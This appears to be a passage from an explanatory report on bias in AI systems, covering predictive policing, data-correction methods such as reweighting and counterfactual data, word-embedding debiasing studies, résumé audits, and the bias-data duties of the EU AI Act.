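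Federal agencies have begun using prediction to choose which drivers to stop. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a Border Patrol programme that scans records from number plate cameras, labels some driving patterns suspicious and flags the vehicles for officers to stop. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) covers a similar use of financial records. Local police then pull over people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation that Techdirt quotes. These systems raise the same problem as patrol forecasts. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they stop, so an agency that judged its methods by those finds alone would learn nothing about the drivers it ignored.

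Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling that person. The ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

British police still use both kinds of tool. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK reported that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the country's total, had used predictive systems, which it said relied on discriminatory data. They include the Metropolitan Police and forces in Manchester and the West Midlands. This count is good evidence of how widely the tools have spread, but it does not show how often officers act on a forecast or whom it affects. In June 2026, Amnesty called for a ban on AI systems that profile people by risk, Computer Weekly reported in *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Liberty, another campaign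 group, calls in *Demand Limits on Police AI* for independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, and for binding rules on what data they can put into it.

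## What correcting the data can and cannot do

Each fault in the data calls for its own remedy, and each remedy has limits.

| Fault | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Collect more examples from the missing group | The new records may have the same flawed labels |
| Historical bias | Give records different weights, or add counterfactual copies (with "he" changed to "she", for example) | Somebody must decide which differences the model should not learn |
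| Label bias | Predict something closer to what matters | The better measure may not exist for people who were turned away |
| Feedback loop | Allow for where the system looked, as with patrol data, and keep looking elsewhere | Looking elsewhere costs money |

Weighting cannot replace collecting more data. In one version of its loan book, the hypothetical lender in the first section had only 100 loans to market traders. Counting each loan 50 times in training would give traders the weight of 5,000 borrowers, but the evidence would still come from only 100 people. An estimate of the traders' repayment rate from 100 loans would usually fall within 6 percentage points of the true 90%, compared with 1 point for 5,000 real loans. Collecting more data has limits too, as the experiments with balanced face datasets showed that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy.

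A better target is often hard to obtain. An employer that distrusts its managers' hiring decisions could train a model on job performance instead, but it has performance records only for the people those managers hired, and the same managers may have written the records. The employer would avoid both problems by asking every applicant for a work sample and having the samples graded without names.

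Lenders can collect the missing data by making trial loans. If the lender that stopped lending to traders after a flood had made 100 small loans to them the next year, the repayment rate would probably have been between 84% and 96%, barely enough to distinguish a recovered market from the flood year, when the rate was 84%. With 400 loans, the range would have been about 87% to 93%, enough to justify lending again.

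### What dataset documentation can reveal

Developers often train models on data that somebody else collected, so they may not know which faults to look for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the creators of a dataset document why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where every component has a datasheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

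*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions to ask about a dataset. Does it identify subpopulations, for example by gender or race? Did the information come from the people it describes or from third parties, and did those people know it was being collected? Could the way the creators processed the data affect future uses?

Honest answers in a datasheet can expose representation bias directly, because a count of people by group shows which groups are missing. They can also warn of label bias. For example, a developer who reads that "offences" means arrests by patrol officers has reason to ask where the officers patrolled. But a datasheet contains only what its writers know. The lender whose collector lost traders' receipts, for instance, would have described its repayment records as complete.

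Dataset documentation often leaves the most useful sections empty. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets came with the most information about their uses and purpose, and the least about how their creators had collected and processed the data, which are the stages where people get left out and labels get distorted.

### Reweighting past hiring decisions

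*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a way to remove the link between group and outcome by weighting records, without changing any of them. Suppose a firm hired 30 of 60 male applicants and 10 of 40 female applicants, or 40% overall. If sex and hiring had been unrelated, it would have hired 40% of each group, or 24 men and 16 women. The method weights each kind of record by the expected number divided by the actual number.

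| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 36 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Hired women | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 24 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40%. During training, the computer multiplies the loss on each example by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake about a hired man.

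The calculation uses only sex and the hiring decision, and it removes the whole gap between men and women. That is appropriate if the men and women who applied were equally qualified on average, or if the firm has decided not to reproduce a difference in qualifications. If the job required an electrician's licence that half of the men and a quarter of the women held, the weights would push the model away from using a requirement that mattered. Kamiran and Calders recognise this problem. In their example, a car insurer finds that more men than women have had several accidents, and they accept that it may refuse more men for that reason. They do not offer a method that allows for such explanations, but leave it to future work.

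The landlord and lost-receipt examples show how much depends on this assumption. In each example, the recorded repayment rates were 90% for one group and 80% for the other, so reweighting would set both groups to 85%. That is wrong in each case, because the true rates were 90% and 80% in the landlord example and 90% for both groups in the lost-receipt example.

Reweighting also leaves each label unchanged. If the firm's managers turned down six women they should have hired, the model still learns from six records labeled "rejected". Another of the paper's methods, called massaging, changes labels. It trains a model on the existing decisions to score every applicant. In this example, it would then relabel the six highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the six lowest-scoring hired men as rejected, which again gives 24 men and 16 women hired. But the scores are based on the managers' decisions,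 so the method picks the women who most resemble the people those managers hired.

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on several datasets, including American census records in which the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men who did so was 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. A decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted high incomes for men more often than for women. The gap was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 without it, so deleting the column didn't help. On Dutch census data, however, deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how well the other columns reveal a person's sex.

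The most effective methods altered borderline cases. One duplicated or removed the records nearest the dividing line between the two outcomes. With the decision tree, it cut the gap in predicted income from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighting also narrowed the gap, but was generally less effective than massaging.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the records themselves contain the gap. Kamiran and Calders proved that if a model reproduces the records perfectly, and must keep selecting the same number of people, the smallest possible loss is

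2 × (first group's share) × (second group's share) × (reduction in the gap)

For the firm above, closing the 25-point gap lowers measured accuracy by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 25, or 12 points, because the new model disagrees with the managers about six women and six men. The accuracy figure is the same whether or not the managers were right about these 12 people. If they were right about all 12, the firm has made 12 mistakes, but if they were prejudiced about all 12, it has corrected 12 mistakes and the apparent loss of accuracy is a gain.

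### Taking gender out of word embeddings

Text has no column for sex to delete or reweight. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the "computer programmer" and "homemaker" analogy, tried to remove gender from the finished word embedding instead. They took ten pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's, and found the direction that the differences had most in common. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, and w is the list of numbers for a word such as "nurse", the corrected list is

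w − (w · g) g

Here w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. The subtraction reduces this value to zero, so by this measure the word is no longer biased. The method leaves words such as "mother" and "queen" unchanged because gender is part of their meaning. A final step places every neutral word at an equal distance from both members of pairs such as "he" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after a correction meant to remove it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the correction had moved all these words in much the same way. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort the corrected embeddings into two clusters without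 gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% expected by chance.

They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% with the uncorrected embedding. A second method, GN-GloVe, is meant to confine gender to a single number during training so that users can drop that number. With GN-GloVe, the classifier was right for 96.5% of the words.

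These tests used the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would be lower for ordinary vocabulary. The tests also show that a system could recover the bias, but not that any particular system would. Gonen and Goldberg worry most about a hiring model trained on biased decisions, which could use the remaining associations as proxies for gender.

### Changing the text before, during and after training

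Counterfactual data changes the text a model is trained on. In the earlier example, "she" followed "The nurse said that" three times as often as "he" did. If a developer adds a copy of every such sentence with the pronoun swapped, the two pronouns become equally common, and the model's best prediction is 50% for each. By design, the altered text no longer reflects the real share of women among nurses.

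Testing corrections to the training text on a full-sized model takes a lot of computing time, because each change means training from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a small model that trains in just over 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the 2018 Google model it resembles. Its training text includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children, and totals 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Words for men made up 2.07% of this text and words for women 1.03%. Although the text was intended for a young audience, 3.39% of its sentences were toxic or hateful.

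The bias measure was the average of the model's CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, the two stereotype tests described earlier. The table summarises the results.

| Stage | Change | Stereotype score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then close to normal |
| Before training | Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
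| Before training | Have Llama 3.3 rewrite toxic sentences politely | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Before training | Randomly change the race or gender of people in the text | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly higher |
| Further training | Use Wikipedia text with swapped terms | Lower, especially for gender | Lower |
| Further training | Penalise stereotyped readings of pronouns | Largest fall at this stage | Largest loss at this stage |
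| After training | Subtract a gender direction | Lower | Varied between models |
| After training | Repeatedly remove whatever reveals race | No lower | Lower |

The experiments that changed the data before training are the most informative because two of them had a control. Adding swapped copies made the text about 59% longer, so Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model on text with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead. Its language ability suffered just as much as that of the model trained on swapped copies, but its stereotype score fell only a little. In the second control, deleting random harmless sentences hurt language ability as much as deleting toxic ones but did not lower the stereotype score as much.

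These controls matter because better language models tend to score as more biased, so a change that only made a model worse at language could also lower its stereotype score. The correlation between language ability and stereotype score was 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. With the controls, there is good evidence that gender imbalance and toxic text each contributed to the small model's stereotypes. Repeating the gender-swapping experiment with four random seeds gave much the same result.

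It is less certain that the findings apply to larger models. Across the methods applied to finished models, the small model's changes had a correlation of 0.98 with BERT's, but that figure comes from only a handful of methods and is calculated using the combination of bias and ability on which the two models agree best. BERT is also tiny by current standards and fills in missing words instead of chatting. The stereotype tests examine the same pairings of people and descriptions that swapping alters, so we would expect swapping to lower the scores even if a hiring tool built on the model still treated women's résumés worse.

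### Stereotype scores and résumé audits seem to disagree

In the résumé audits, many newer models favoured women or Black applicants, the reverse of what most people would expect from stereotyped text. If stereotypes come from the text and survive later training, newer models should treat job applicants much as older ones did. Yahia and colleagues did find that post-training hardly changed overall stereotype scores.

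This is probably partly because a stereotype score compares the probabilities of two sentences, while an audit records a decision. A model can link nurses with women and still prefer a woman for an engineering job. A stereotype may even help the group it describes. For example, a model that associates women with conscientiousness may favor them when an employer wants conscientious staff.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) provides some evidence that stereotype scores miss changes in behaviour. When each test item began with a sentence stating that common stereotypes about social groups are true, the English scores of ten models rose by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. A sentence stating that the stereotypes are false changed the scores by less than 0.3 points. Much of post-training teaches a model to act on what people tell it, so a score that barely responds to a direct statement about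 stereotypes may also miss the effects of training that changes the model's decisions.

A second possibility is that companies train their chatbots specifically to avoid disadvantaging women and minorities. The open models that Yahia and colleagues followed through post-training may have had less of this training than the commercial models in most audits. Such training could also go too far and favour these groups. Training that covered names but not dialect would fit Törnberg's finding that models penalised African American English but not typically Black names.

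Newer models may also have been trained on more text about discrimination in hiring, or on less of the text in which the old associations were strongest. GPT-3.5 and its successors differ in both pre-training and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which of the two stages reversed a preference.

Researchers could separate these explanations with open models. They would take two models pre-trained on different text and give each two versions of post-training, identical except that one includes examples about treating people equally. They would then run the same résumé audit and stereotype tests on all four models. If the preference for women or Black applicants appears only with the added examples, post-training caused it. If it appears in both versions of one model and neither version of the other, the pre-training text caused it. If the hiring decisions change but the stereotype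 scores don't, the scores are a poor guide to how a model will treat applicants.

Researchers should also audit the models before post-training, though this is difficult. Yahia and colleagues found that early copies of a model often could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even when given five examples. Researchers could avoid needing a written answer by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each résumé. The audit should vary dialect as well as names, to show whether any correction extends beyond the signals developers usually test.

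### Measuring bias without recording race or sex

Most of these remedies require knowing who belongs to which group. The weights in the hiring example depend on each applicant's sex, although Kamiran and Calders designed their methods so that the finished model does not need it. An employer without records of applicants' sex can't calculate the weights or compare selection rates between men and women.

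Guessing people's group from their names is a common substitute for recorded data, but it tends to hide gaps between groups. Suppose an employer selects 30% of men and 20% of women from equal numbers of applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. If software mislabels the sex of a quarter of each group, the people it labels as men are 75% men and 25% women, and the reverse is true of those it labels as women. The selection rates for the two labeled groups are then 27.5% and 22.5%. The measured ratio is 0.82, so an employer that clearly fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. Such errors shrink the measured gap whenever they are unrelated to who gets selected.

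Asking applicants directly is more accurate, but some will refuse, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to refuse. A correspondence audit needs no personal data because the researchers invent the applicants, but it tests only the signals the researchers vary.

European privacy law makes the problem harder for some characteristics than for others, because it gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed protected data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, moved that exception into a new Article 4a and widened it to cover organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI.

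The exception allows developers to use protected data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. For AI that is not high-risk, the article permits this use but does not require it, so an employer or company that does not want to find a gap can still choose not to look for one.

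### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the act is the closest thing in European law to a general duty to correct biased data. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The current text covers training and testing data (European Commission, *Article 10*).

Several of its duties match the faults described here. Data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, which addresses representation bias. Developers must state what they assume the data measure. The developers of a crime forecast, for example, would have to state that it relies on arrests, which would let readers see the risk of label bias. Developers must also look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, harm people's health and safety or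 damage their fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs in a feedback loop. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

The article's binding text requires datasets to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", although the European Commission introduces it by saying that they must be free of errors. The text does not name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups. A developer could satisfy the wording on representative data with accurate records of an unequal labour market, so only the separate duty to look for discrimination and act on it could require developers to deal with historical bias. How far that duty goes will depend on technical standards and on the authorities that enforce it.

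None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for recruitment and police systems in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include software made for police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could keep using a screening tool that was on sale in November 2027, and its developer would never have to examine the training data under Article 10 unless the tool was significantly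 redesigned.
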